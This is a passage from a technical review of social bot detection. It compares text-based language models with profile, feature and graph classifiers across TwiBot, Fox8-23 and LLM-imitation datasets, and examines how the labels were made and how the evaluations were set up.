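Gromov and colleagues report scores of at least 0.96 in every language, but for each language they chose the best of about 45 combinations by its score on the test data. Someone with a new language wouldn't know which combination to use, and a wrong choice could lower the score by 0.3 or more. Their SVM and decision tree scores on one group of features are identical in all 20 cases, which looks like a copying error. The literary texts are at least 100 words long, far longer than tweets, so a detector for social media would have much less text to measure.

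Labelled bots are scarce in most languages. Rangel and Rosso cite two Arabic detectors, with accuracies of 92% and 98.7%, and researchers had to buy automated retweets and votes to obtain some of the bots for the second. *Zero and Few-shot Learning for Author Profiling* (2022) tries to reduce the need for labels by starting from models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model can estimate whether a sentence such as "the author is a bot" follows from an account's posts, with few or no labelled accounts. The experiments use BART for English and XLM-RoBERTa for Spanish, and include bot detection among seven tasks. The method may suit tasks like hate speech detection better than bot detection, because the text of a job advert, for example, rarely implies that a program posted it.

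## Whole accounts on TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22: text against profile and network data

The PAN contest gave detectors only 100 tweets per account. TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, two large collections of labelled Twitter accounts, also include profiles and follow links, so researchers can compare models that read tweets with models that use the rest of the account. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, compared a RoBERTa text model with LightGBM, a feature-based classifier made of boosted decision trees. RoBERTa had a lower F1 than LightGBM on both collections, scoring 0.765 against 0.850 on TwiBot-20 and 0.548 against 0.567 on TwiBot-22.

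The gap on TwiBot-20 is probably due largely to how the researchers labelled the accounts, and the gap on TwiBot-22 is small enough that a different decision threshold could reverse it. BERT-style models do much better when they are also given the profile, but the tweets then seem to add only a few points.

### TwiBot-20 and the verified accounts

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) built *TwiBot-20* to cover more than one topic or campaign. They began with 40 accounts from politics, business, entertainment and sport, such as @SpeakerPelosi and @amazon, and followed the links between accounts for up to three steps. By September 2020 they had 229,573 users, with up to 200 recent tweets each. They labelled 11,826 of these users, 6,589 of them as bots.

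Five paid annotators judged each account. Their guidelines listed five signs of a bot, four of which concerned the tweets: unoriginal content, repeated tweets, links to scams or adverts, and irrelevant links. If at least four annotators agreed, their verdict became the label. Otherwise the researchers sent the account a simple question and judged the reply, or examined the account themselves and dropped it if they couldn't agree.

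Labels based on these signs should help a text model. But the researchers overrode the annotators by labelling every Twitter-verified account as human. A classifier that uses verification status can get all those accounts right from that feature alone, while a text model has only the tweets to go on. Hays and colleagues' one-question tree used verification status to reach 82%.

### TwiBot-22 and labels made by classifiers

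Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *TwiBot-22*, collected a million users and 88 million tweets in early 2022, starting from the account of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They couldn't label a million accounts by hand, so classifiers did most of the work:

1. Researchers from their own group judged 1,000 random accounts, with five judges for each, and the majority decided. They set 200 of these accounts aside as a check.
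2. They wrote eight rules, based on evidence such as spam keywords and the verification mark, and trained seven classifiers on the other 800 accounts. Three of the classifiers used only profile data, such as account age and follower count. The other four were neural networks that also used RoBERTa's vectors for the tweets and the profile description.
3. They discarded the 40% of each classifier's decisions that were least certain.
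4. A program called Snorkel weighed the remaining votes and gave each account a probability of being a bot. They trained a final network on these probabilities, and its output became the label.

This process labelled 139,943 accounts as bots and 860,057 as human. The labels matched the experts' verdicts on 90.5% of the 200 accounts set aside, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But labelling every account human would have matched 86% of the verdicts if those 200 accounts had the same share of humans as the whole collection.

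The 90.5% doesn't measure the same thing as the "80% accuracy standard" in TwiBot-20, which was the score that annotators had to exceed on easy test questions. Feng, Tan and colleagues nevertheless compare the two, and Veit and Lones repeat the difference as an improvement of 10.5%. Better evidence on label quality comes from a separate study in which six researchers judged 500 accounts from each collection and agreed more often with TwiBot-22's labels.

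When classifiers label a dataset, the labels can favour similar classifiers in a later test. Suppose a woman joined Twitter last month, has six followers and tweets about her garden. The profile-based classifiers used for labelling have learned that new accounts with few followers are usually bots, and they outvote the others, so she is wrongly labelled a bot. A random forest that has learned the same rule will be scored as correct, while a text model that identifies her as human from her tweets will be scored as wrong.

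A RoBERTa model may also get some of this advantage. Veit and Lones describe all seven classifiers used for labelling as feature-based, but four of them also used RoBERTa's vectors. Graph-based detectors may benefit most, because three of those four were graph networks.

A graph network starts with a vector for each account. In these detectors, the vector combines profile data with RoBERTa's vectors for the text. Each layer then updates the vector using the vectors of the account's neighbours, such as the accounts it follows. An account with an ordinary profile and ordinary tweets can therefore get a high bot score if most of its neighbours look like bots. If an account has no neighbours, the network uses only the account's own data.

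Feng, Tan and colleagues tested six graph networks that start from the same account data. Three of them, including BotRGCN (an R-GCN), are of types that were used to help label TwiBot-22.

| Graph network | Type used for TwiBot-22's labels | Accuracy, TwiBot-20 | Accuracy, TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGT | no | 86.9% | 74.9% |
| SimpleHGN | no | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| RGT | no | 86.6% | 76.5% |
| BotRGCN | yes | 85.8% | 79.7% |
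| GAT | yes | 83.3% | 79.5% |
| GCN | yes | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The three types that helped to make the TwiBot-22 labels come last on TwiBot-20 but first on TwiBot-22, where they are the three most accurate of all the detectors tested. Their simpler designs might suit TwiBot-22 for other reasons, but the reversal is what one would expect if detectors gain from resembling the labelling classifiers.

### RoBERTa against LightGBM

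Qian and colleagues also tested on a third collection, MGStBot-large, but don't say where its accounts or labels came from. These are the F1 scores of five of their detectors:

| Detector | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 | MGStBot-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.765 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| LightGBM | 0.850 | 0.567 | 0.850 |
| Kantepe-LR | 0.856 | 0.477 | 0.803 |
| BotRGCN | 0.879 | 0.577 | 0.736 |
| CSC (their own system) | 0.883 | 0.596 | 0.853 |

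Kantepe-LR is a simpler feature-based classifier, modelled on a 2017 detector that used both account and text features. On TwiBot-22, RoBERTa beats it by 0.071 but loses to LightGBM, so even on one dataset the result depends on which feature-based classifier RoBERTa is compared with.

The paper doesn't list the exact inputs of RoBERTa and LightGBM. It describes text as posts and profile descriptions, and treats account age, verification, follower counts and behaviour as separate kinds of data. RoBERTa therefore probably received the text and LightGBM the account features. If so, the two models differ in their input data as well as their method.

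On TwiBot-20, LightGBM classified 81.2% of the accounts correctly and RoBERTa 71.4%. LightGBM did no better than the decision tree that checks only whether an account is verified, so much of its ten-point lead over RoBERTa could come from verification status. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.765, but calling every account a bot would give an F1 of about 0.72, because more than half of the labelled accounts are bots.

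Qian and colleagues kept RoBERTa frozen on MGStBot-large, so the largest gap, 0.131, isn't evidence about fine-tuning. LightGBM also beat BotRGCN by 0.114 on that collection, so its account features must be unusually informative or its follow links unusually unhelpful.

### Why the order changes on TwiBot-22

RoBERTa has the lower F1 on TwiBot-22 but the higher accuracy, 69.9% against 63.3%. The explanation depends on how many of the test accounts are bots. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *CB-MTE*, list a precision of 0.748 and a recall of 0.468 for BotRGCN in the original benchmark. At those rates, for every 100 bots, BotRGCN would miss about 53 and wrongly flag about 16 people, making 69 mistakes. Its accuracy was 79.7%, so those 69 mistakes are 20.3% of about 340 accounts. Bots must therefore make up about 29% of the test set, twice their share of the whole collection.

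Qian and colleagues tested on 100,000 accounts, which is the size of the benchmark's test set. If theirs also has 29% bots, their scores imply roughly these rates:

| | RoBERTa | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged as bots | 37% | 55% |
| Bots caught | 62% | 81% |
| Precision | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 0.699 | 0.633 |
| F1 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AUC | 0.747 | 0.778 |

LightGBM flagged many more accounts as bots, so it caught more bots but also wrongly flagged more people. Those errors lowered its F1 less than its accuracy, because F1 doesn't count correctly identified humans. Both models were less accurate than labelling every account human, which would be right about 71% of the time.

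LightGBM's AUC is also higher, by 0.032, but it varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.042, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

F1 on TwiBot-22 depends heavily on the classification threshold. In one experiment, Qian and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.594 with a threshold of 0.19, chosen on validation accounts. The same scores gave an F1 of 0.436 with the usual threshold of 0.5. That drop is eight times as large as LightGBM's lead over RoBERTa, and it's unclear from the paper whether both of those models had tuned thresholds.

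A second comparison in the paper gives the opposite result. The CSC system has separate models for text, profile, behaviour and the follow graph. With tuned thresholds, the text model had the best F1 and AUC of the four on TwiBot-22, although its F1 fell sharply when the researchers gave bots text written by people. The best model without the graph, apparently the text model, scored 0.590, compared with 0.580 for the best graph model and 0.596 for the complete system. Text and account features therefore seem about equally useful on TwiBot-22, as far as one can tell from its labels.

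### Reading the profile as text

A BERT-style model can use profile data if researchers write it out as text, such as "followers: 187". Veit and Lones did this with samples of 1,000 TwiBot-22 users. Their scores imply that half of the users were bots, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

They trained three encoders on labelled accounts. They also tested three decoders, models that generate text, by describing an account in a prompt and asking whether it was a bot. The decoders were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights, and far weaker than current ones. Each model first read only the profile, then the profile with the account's three latest tweets.

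| Model | Accuracy, profile only | Change with three tweets | Accounts left unanswered, profile only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.759 | 0.000 | 0% |
| DistilBERT | 0.759 | −0.004 | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 0.770 | −0.015 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.505 | −0.040 | 5% |
| Mistral | 0.299 | −0.053 | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.569 | −0.156 | 2% |

Mistral scores far below guessing because its missing answers count as errors. On the accounts that each decoder classified, all three were right 53% to 58% of the time, so Mistral judged accounts no worse than the others.

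Better prompts raised the score of a larger version of Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion weights, from 0.558 to 0.655. Veit and Lones showed it four example accounts and told it to look for signs such as a recent creation date. RoBERTa reached 0.774 after they tuned its training settings. However, the encoders had been trained on many more labelled accounts, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of training than for a difference between encoder and decoder designs.

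Veit and Lones conclude that the tweets added noise. That is plausible for the decoders, but the encoders' scores changed by no more than about two standard deviations, and two encoders' scores hardly changed. Three tweets are also too few to show the repetition that exposed many bots in the PAN contest. The result is a reason to doubt the value of three tweets, but it is weak evidence about the value of 100 or 200.

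The study has no feature-based baseline. A random forest trained on the same follower counts and dates as numbers would have shown whether RoBERTa gains anything from processing them as text. Without that comparison, the accuracy of 0.77 shows only that the profile contains useful evidence.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LGB*, also wrote the profile as text, including the verification mark, and followed it with the description and the tweets. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa classified 84.7% of the TwiBot-20 accounts correctly, 13 points above the RoBERTa model and 3.5 points above the LightGBM model that Qian and colleagues tested. The experiments differ in other ways, and Zhou and colleagues have no feature-based baseline either, but the result suggests that a BERT-style model can match or beat a feature-based classifier when it has the same profile data. Two prompted decoders did badly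 in this study too, with accuracies between 48% and 54% on the two collections.

### What tweets add to a profile

The TwiBot-22 benchmark allows a rough comparison of text with profile and network data, because Feng, Tan and colleagues ran detectors that use different kinds of evidence on the same accounts. They also removed the graph from BotRGCN, leaving an ordinary neural network that uses profile data and RoBERTa's vectors for the text.

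| Evidence | Detector | Accuracy, TwiBot-20 | Accuracy, TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | RoBERTa vectors and a small network | 75.5% | 72.1% |
| Profile | SGBot, a random forest | 81.6% | 75.1% |
| Text and profile | BotRGCN without its graph | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Text, profile and follow links | BotRGCN | 85.7% | 79.7% |

Adding profile data to the text raises accuracy by 7.1 points on TwiBot-20 and 3.3 on TwiBot-22, while adding text to the profile data raises it by only 1.0 and 0.3 points. The profile-only model is a random forest and the combined model is a neural network, so these smaller gains could come from the change of method instead of the text. On TwiBot-20, the random forest has the higher F1, 0.849 against 0.838.

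RoBERTa appears to have been frozen in these tests, which probably understates how well text can identify bots. When Zhou and colleagues left out fine-tuning, the accuracy of their combined text and graph system fell by 9 to 17 points, depending on the collection and the type of graph network. Their text includes the profile, so some of the gain from fine-tuning must come from learning to use follower counts and dates. They didn't test the tweets separately.

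Cheng and colleagues measured the gains from text and network data separately. On a balanced set of 10,000 TwiBot-22 accounts, they gave CatBoost, another boosted-tree classifier, 32 features that they call metadata. Most describe the account, but a few describe its tweets, such as their average length and their similarity to one another. CatBoost reached an F1 of 0.788 with these features alone. Adding DistilBERT's vectors for the tweets raised it by 0.02 to 0.03, and adding features of the follow graph raised it by 0.03 to 0.04. With all three, the F1 was 0.847.

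The tweet vectors alone reached an accuracy of only 58.4%, against 80.7% for the metadata. But this was a weak test of the text, because Cheng and colleagues removed retweets, punctuation, emojis and common words, took the classification token's vector from a DistilBERT model that they hadn't fine-tuned, and compressed its 768 numbers to 16. The text still added 0.02, and it might add more with a fine-tuned model.

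They also report an F1 score 0.23 higher than BotRGCN's, but the two scores come from different test data, so the gap doesn't measure how much better their system is. Their 0.808 is an average over five balanced sets, while BotRGCN's 0.575 comes from the full collection, where bots make up a smaller share of the test data.

### When follow links help

Zhou and colleagues found that adding the follow graph to their fine-tuned RoBERTa raised accuracy only slightly, from 84.7% to 85.1% on TwiBot-20 and from 80.0% to 80.4% on a balanced sample of 162,865 accounts from TwiBot-22. Feng, Tan and colleagues found that the graph in BotRGCN added three to four points, perhaps because the model's frozen text vectors left more room for improvement.

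The benefit also depends on how many links the data contains. In the network that Zhou and colleagues analysed, 31% of the accounts had no neighbours and another 25% had only one. Fine-tuned RoBERTa was more accurate than a graph network on these accounts, while the graph network was generally better on accounts with more than two neighbours.

Much of this isolation comes from the data collection. An account can follow hundreds of others, but the graph includes a link only if both accounts are in the collection. The full TwiBot-22 dataset has about 3.7 follow links per account, and the balanced sample has 0.9. A graph network could perform better for a platform with access to every link than it did in these tests.

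### Profiles without any tweets

BotArtist, a detector that Shevtsov and colleagues built to use only profile data, scored higher than RoBERTa on both datasets, which on its own might suggest that text is unnecessary. It starts from 49 features of a single profile, such as the share of digits in the user name, and keeps the most useful ones. Its F1 was 0.822 on TwiBot-20 and 0.582 on TwiBot-22, compared with 0.731 and 0.205 for RoBERTa.

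The second gap is weak evidence about how profile data compares with text. Shevtsov and colleagues tuned BotArtist's threshold but took RoBERTa's score from the benchmark, where the model seems to have missed most of the bots. When Qian and colleagues ran a RoBERTa model on TwiBot-22, it scored 0.548, only 0.034 below BotArtist. Fine-tuning may explain part of the improvement over the benchmark's RoBERTa score, but a better threshold probably explains much of it.

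On TwiBot-20, BotArtist's lead of 0.091 is harder to dismiss, though it uses verification as a feature. Two classifiers that are also feature-based scored higher still. SGBot reached 0.849, and a random forest that combined account features with hand-chosen features from the latest 20 tweets reached 0.865.

When Shevtsov and colleagues trained each detector on nine datasets combined, BotArtist's F1 fell only slightly, to 0.803 on TwiBot-20 and 0.569 on TwiBot-22. SGBot's F1 on TwiBot-20 fell from 0.849 to 0.152. TwiBot-22 supplies about nine-tenths of the labelled accounts in the combined data, and most of those are human, so SGBot may have learned to label nearly every account human. BotArtist's training corrected for such imbalances, so its advantage may come more from that correction than from its choice of features.

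### Testing on another community

Nearly all these results come from in-domain tests. For a harder test, Feng, Tan and colleagues picked ten communities in TwiBot-22, each with 5,000 bots and 5,000 humans. They trained detectors on one community at a time and tested them on the others. BotRGCN had the best average accuracy, 3.7 points above RGT.

The ranking of the other detectors changed. GAT had beaten LOBO, a random forest that uses account and text features, by 3.8 points in the ordinary test on TwiBot-22, but it scored 2.6 points lower than LOBO across communities. A graph network can apparently learn patterns of one community that don't hold in the next, and a simple feature-based classifier may then be safer. Even this test doesn't fix the problem with the labels, because the same classifiers labelled all ten communities.

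## Posts written by large language models

On TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, tweets added little to the profile information. They could become even weaker evidence now that bot operators can use large language models (LLMs) to write posts, which often pass for a person's. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues tested how well fine-tuned models and a classifier built on text features recognised such posts. On single messages, XLM-RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.969 and the feature-based classifier 0.858. Both did far worse on tweets from a real botnet, at 0.714 and 0.602, but averaging the scores of each account's tweets improved both results considerably.

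Both classifiers used only the text, so XLM-RoBERTa's lead comes from the method. Other evidence may still identify these bots better than text does. In other experiments from 2026, a text model missed many bots once they posted human-written text, and profile data alone identified the same botnet almost perfectly.

### Imitating real users

Trokhymovych and colleagues collected discussions in 17 languages from 20 Reddit forums and 16 public Telegram chats. From each they picked up to 200 people who had taken part in at least 15 threads, and had an LLM imitate them:

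1. They set aside the newer half of a person's threads, up to 20, as the ones to imitate.
2. An LLM read up to ten of the older threads and wrote a short persona, with the person's languages and the topics they liked and disliked.
3. A second LLM received the persona and the target thread, and wrote a reply at the point where the person had replied. It had to use the person's language and about the same number of words.
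4. In half of the set-ups, this LLM also received the five older threads most similar to the target, so that it could copy the person's style.

Gemma 3n (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (235 billion) wrote the replies. Each model wrote with and without the older threads, so one human message could have four imitations. The researchers also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks with plain ones, unless the person had used them, because these characters often reveal LLM-written text. After filtering, they had 73,521 human messages and 263,594 pairs of a human message and an imitation.

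The human and the LLM answer the same thread in the same language, so a detector gains nothing by learning the topic, unlike in the Cresci data. The imitations are still shorter than the human messages (136 characters on average against 156) and contain fewer links (0.6% against 4.2%). If those percentages are shares of messages, a rule based only on links would have an AUC of about 0.52, so links can't explain much of the detectors' success.

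The researchers reserved about a quarter of each channel's users for testing, or at least 50 in small channels, and kept all of their messages out of the training data. Detectors could not gain by recognising an author, as they probably could in TweepFake. The test is still in-domain because it uses the same channels and the same two LLMs as the training data. The Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, so no modern LLM wrote the human ones. The Telegram messages run to April 2025, and some of those labelled human may be automated.

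### Text features against fine-tuned models

Trokhymovych and colleagues built their feature-based classifier by training CatBoost on the language of each message and on hand-chosen linguistic features computed with LFTK. They kept only LFTK's general features, which work in any language. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa in the usual way for three passes through the data. They also adapted Gemma 3, a text-generating model with 1 billion weights, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

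The three pretrained models scored similarly, with 0.961 for mBERT, 0.964 for Gemma and 0.969 for XLM-RoBERTa. In a random pair of one human-written and one LLM-written message, the feature-based classifier gave the human message the higher bot score 14.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% for XLM-RoBERTa.

A stronger baseline, such as a tuned n-gram classifier like the one that won the PAN contest, might have narrowed the gap.

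XLM-RoBERTa's lead was largest where the imitations were hardest to detect:

| Test messages | Text features | XLM-RoBERTa | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemma 3n | 0.901 | 0.978 | 0.077 |
| Written by Qwen3 | 0.817 | 0.961 | 0.144 |
| Written without the person's older threads | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.085 |
| Written with the person's older threads | 0.817 | 0.953 | 0.136 |
| Reddit | 0.877 | 0.980 | 0.103 |
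| Telegram | 0.835 | 0.954 | 0.119 |
| 50 to 150 characters | 0.854 | 0.976 | 0.122 |

Switching the generator from Gemma 3n to Qwen3 lowered the feature-based classifier's score by 0.084 and XLM-RoBERTa's by only 0.017. Giving the LLM the person's older threads lowered their scores by 0.084 and 0.033, respectively. The feature-based classifier plausibly lost more because a good imitation matches a person's general habits, such as sentence length, before it matches their choice of words in context. Trokhymovych and colleagues attribute the difference between the generators to size, but the models also come from different companies, so size may not be the only cause. Both generators are well behind current LLMs, whose posts are probably harder to detect.

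How well a single message can be classified depends heavily on its length. XLM-RoBERTa's AUC was 0.920 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.990 on those over 150. Even on the shortest messages, it had a higher AUC than the feature-based classifier had on messages of 50 to 150 characters.

### Seventeen languages

XLM-RoBERTa beat the text features in every language, but by very different amounts. These five languages cover the range:

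| Language | Text features | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.760 | 0.907 | 0.951 | 0.191 |
| Bulgarian | 0.818 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.160 |
| Spanish | 0.837 | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.120 |
| English | 0.909 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.069 |
| Chinese | 0.716 | 0.703 | 0.733 | 0.017 |

The features did best in English, perhaps because the software that extracts them is most developed for English. A comparison in English alone would have understated the advantage of fine-tuning for most of the other languages.

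Chinese is the exception, with XLM-RoBERTa nearly tying the text features and mBERT scoring slightly below them. Trokhymovych and colleagues don't explain this. The writing system is unlikely to be the whole reason, since XLM-RoBERTa reached 0.941 in Japanese. An XLM-RoBERTa model they had trained on other data scored 0.440 in Chinese, worse than guessing, so the problem may lie in the Chinese messages themselves. Automated posts among the supposedly human ones would lower the scores, but nobody has checked for them.

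That other training data came from *MultiSocial* (2024), a collection of human and machine-generated posts in 22 languages from five platforms. The paper's best detectors also performed similarly across languages. Most of the machine-generated posts in the collection are rephrasings of human ones, which matters when detectors are tested on real bots.

### A botnet that gave itself away

To test on real bots, Trokhymovych and colleagues used Fox8-23, a collection from *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023). ChatGPT used to refuse some requests with a stock reply containing the words "as an AI language model", and a bot operator mistakenly let bots post these refusals. To build the collection, Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it.

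Most of those accounts seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But 1,140 of them linked to fox8.news or one of two other suspicious websites. These accounts followed and replied to one another, promoted cryptocurrency and posted stolen selfies, so Yang and Menczer concluded that they formed one botnet. About four-fifths of the refusals were responses to requests for harmful or hateful text.

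Yang and Menczer added 1,140 human accounts, 285 from each of four older collections, including Gilani's and Varol's. The human tweets predate ChatGPT by years, so their labels are fairly reliable. However, the bots tweeted about cryptocurrency in 2023, while the humans tweeted earlier and about many subjects, so a detector trained on Fox8-23 could learn the topic or the date instead of the signs of an LLM. Trokhymovych and colleagues didn't train on this data, so their detectors can't have learned that shortcut from it.

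Existing detectors did badly on the botnet. Botometer, which relies heavily on account features, scored almost none of the bots above the middle of its scale. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, and the accounts averaged 74 followers, so they looked like ordinary users. GPTZero, a commercial detector of LLM-written text, gave scores near zero even to the refusals.

OpenAI's text classifier was more useful. By averaging its scores over each account's tweets, Yang and Menczer separated bots from humans with an F1 of 0.84, though they chose the threshold on the same accounts. The same threshold also flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the wrongly flagged accounts had posted only one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored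 over 60 out of 100. OpenAI has since withdrawn the classifier.

### Training data against choice of model

The table shows AUC on Fox8-23. "Imitations" are the paired messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues created. Fast-DetectGPT needs no training because it scores a text by how predictable its words are to a language model.

| Detector | Training data | Single messages | Whole accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
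| Fast-DetectGPT | none | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | MultiSocial | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Text features | imitations | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | imitations | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| mBERT | imitations | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3 | imitations | 0.722 | 0.941 |

On single messages from Fox8-23, XLM-RoBERTa trained on imitations leads the text features by 0.112, almost exactly its lead in the in-domain test. This is a smaller relative improvement, however, because the model ranks only 28% fewer pairs wrongly than the text features do on Fox8-23, compared with nearly four-fifths fewer in-domain.

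The training data mattered more than the model, and a BERT-style model trained on unsuitable data can do worse than a feature-based classifier trained on better data. The XLM-RoBERTa trained on MultiSocial had an AUC of 0.974 on data like its training data but 0.582 on the botnet, below a feature-based classifier trained on imitations. Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that a detector doesn't learn enough about real bots from rephrased posts. That may be right, although MultiSocial also differs in its generators, platforms and languages.

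The message-level scores also have an upper limit. About 38% of what the bots posted was retweets or quotes, and Yang and Menczer can't guarantee that ChatGPT wrote all the rest. Trokhymovych and colleagues don't mention removing retweets. If 38% of the bots' messages are indistinguishable from human ones, even a detector that recognises all the others perfectly would have an AUC of only about 0.81. An AUC of 0.72 would then be closer to the best possible score than it seems.

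### Averaging over an account's messages

Averaging helps because errors on separate messages partly cancel out. A rough calculation, which is not from the study, shows how much it could help. Suppose the scores of human messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of bot messages follow the same curve shifted upwards by d. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to d = 0.82. Averaging n independent messages leaves the shift unchanged but divides the spread by √n, so d grows by a factor of √n. For 20 messages,

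AUC = Φ(0.82 × √20 / √2) = Φ(2.61) ≈ 0.995

When Trokhymovych and colleagues drew 20 random messages from each account, mBERT's AUC was about 0.97, which the formula predicts for only 10 independent messages. Some shortfall is expected because errors tend to cluster in certain accounts, as they did in Kenyeres and Kovács's experiment. A correlation of only about 0.05 between the scores of messages from the same account would explain the whole difference.

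Adding more tweets therefore brings diminishing returns. In Fox8-23, bots average 131 tweets each and humans 191, yet mBERT's final AUC is 0.989, which the formula gives for about 15 independent messages.

Message-level scores also predict account-level scores poorly. Gemma and mBERT were almost equal on single messages, but mBERT led by 0.048 on accounts. The text features gained most from averaging, perhaps because their errors vary more from one tweet to the next. Someone choosing a model by in-domain score would have picked XLM-RoBERTa, which beat the features by 0.065 on accounts, instead of mBERT, which beat them by 0.082.

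mBERT's lead still matters in practice. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people would catch about 82% of the bots with mBERT and 32% with text features. Both figures are probably too high, because the average scores of human accounts in Yang and Menczer's experiment were nearly four times as spread out as those of bots. More people would therefore have unusually high scores than under the bell-curve assumption.

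All 1,140 bots also belong to one botnet, so the study's margin of error for mBERT, 0.002, reflects the choice of accounts but not how results might differ for another campaign. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that bots that reveal themselves are relatively easy to spot, and that LLMs have improved since 2023. A more careful operator could filter out the refusals and vary the instructions between accounts.

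### Giving bots human text

A detector that reads only text would fail if bots' posts were indistinguishable from human ones. Qian and colleagues simulated something close to this on TwiBot-22. They replaced the text of selected bots with text from matched human accounts and left the bots' follow links, profiles and behaviour unchanged. On a balanced test set, the F1 of their text model fell from 0.922 to 0.678, and its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.60. The performance of their graph model and combined system remained stable.

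The scores imply that, for every 100 bots and 100 people in the test, the text model behaved roughly like this:

| | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100 | 17 |
| Human text | 60 | 17 |

If the replacement had removed every clue, the model should have flagged the bots about as often as it flagged people, which was 17% of the time. It still flagged 60% of the bots, so some clues must have remained. The bots may have kept their profile descriptions, or the matching may have favoured people who write rather like bots.

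The starting point was also unusually high. On the whole of TwiBot-22, their models reached an F1 of at most about 0.60. The text model's starting recall was exactly 1.00, so they seem to have selected bots it had already caught, in which case its recall could only fall.

Qian and colleagues changed only the text, so we can learn little from the graph model's stability about which evidence is harder to fake. A bot operator can also buy followers or copy a real person's profile. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes to several kinds of evidence at once, and they describe the experiment as a controlled proxy for LLM-driven bots.

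The test is also harder than detecting text from most LLMs would be, because these bots posted text that people wrote. The imitations of Trokhymovych and colleagues, by contrast, still contained enough traces for XLM-RoBERTa to detect most of them. The result applies most directly to bots that copy other people's posts, which requires no LLM.

### Simulated bots on Reddit

Qian and colleagues got a very different result on BotSim-24, a collection of 1,906 bots and 1,000 people in which LLMs run the simulated bots in a Reddit-like setting. The researchers removed names, user identifiers and the bots' character descriptions, which might have identified the bots, and trained separate models on the text and on the other evidence.

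| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Posts and profile text | 0.994 |
| Behaviour and comment network | 0.987 |
| Both | 0.998 |

Text scored 0.007 higher, but that difference is about as large as the variation between the three random splits of the data. The result shows that LLM-written posts can be easy to recognise when a detector trains on the same simulation, but the detector may not recognise another operator's bots, whose prompts and generator would differ.

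### Profile data on the same bots

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, tested a combined detector on both Fox8-23 and BotSim-24. It uses three kinds of data:

- **Profile:** GPT-2 encodes the name, location and description, and a small neural network handles numbers such as the follower count.
- **Interaction:** As in the digital DNA method, the detector turns an account's history into a string of letters. It then measures how far the string can be compressed. A repetitive history compresses well.
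- **Tweets:** Fast-DetectGPT and an older detector, GLTR, score each tweet for signs of machine generation. The system keeps only summaries of the scores, such as their mean and maximum.

Wang and colleagues removed each kind of data in turn. These are the F1 scores:

| Data used | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| Profile and interaction | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Profile only | 0.985 | 0.990 |
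| Interaction only | 0.874 | 0.447 |
| Tweets only | 0.835 | 0.795 |

Profile data alone matched the full system on Fox8-23 and beat it on BotSim-24, so the tweet scores added nothing. But this is a weak test of whether tweets can help, because no model was trained on their wording. Qian and colleagues trained a text model directly on BotSim-24 and reached 0.994, compared with 0.795 here. Their text included profile descriptions, which may explain part of the difference, but most of the information in the posts is probably also lost when they are reduced to scores from two ready-made detectors.

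The profile result on Fox8-23 also needs caution because Wang and colleagues divided the accounts at random, so bots from the same botnet appear in both training and test data. The human profiles also probably date from years before the bots' profiles, so any change on Twitter in between could separate the two groups. Botometer, which also used profile data but was trained on other bots, missed nearly the whole botnet. Profile data seems to work very well for finding more members of a known botnet, which is an easier task than the one Trokhymovych and colleagues gave their text models.

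Wang and colleagues also compared language models as encoders of the profile text. The Fox8-23 test set has 456 accounts, so the accuracies translate into small numbers of errors:

| Encoder of the profile text | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.985 | 7 |
| BERT | 0.974 | 12 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.961 | 18 |
| None | 0.956 | 20 |
| RoBERTa | 0.950 | 23 |

BERT eliminated eight of the 20 errors that the system made without the profile text, while RoBERTa added three. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is more sensitive to the irregularities of LLM-written text, but a gap of five accounts between GPT-2 and BERT could easily be chance. The training settings may matter more. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for GPT-2 and chose 0.0005, which is higher than the 0.0004 at which Sun, Qiu and colleagues had failed to train BERT. If they used the same rate for the other encoders,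 RoBERTa's poor score may not reflect what the model can do.

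## Training on thirteen datasets and testing on two others

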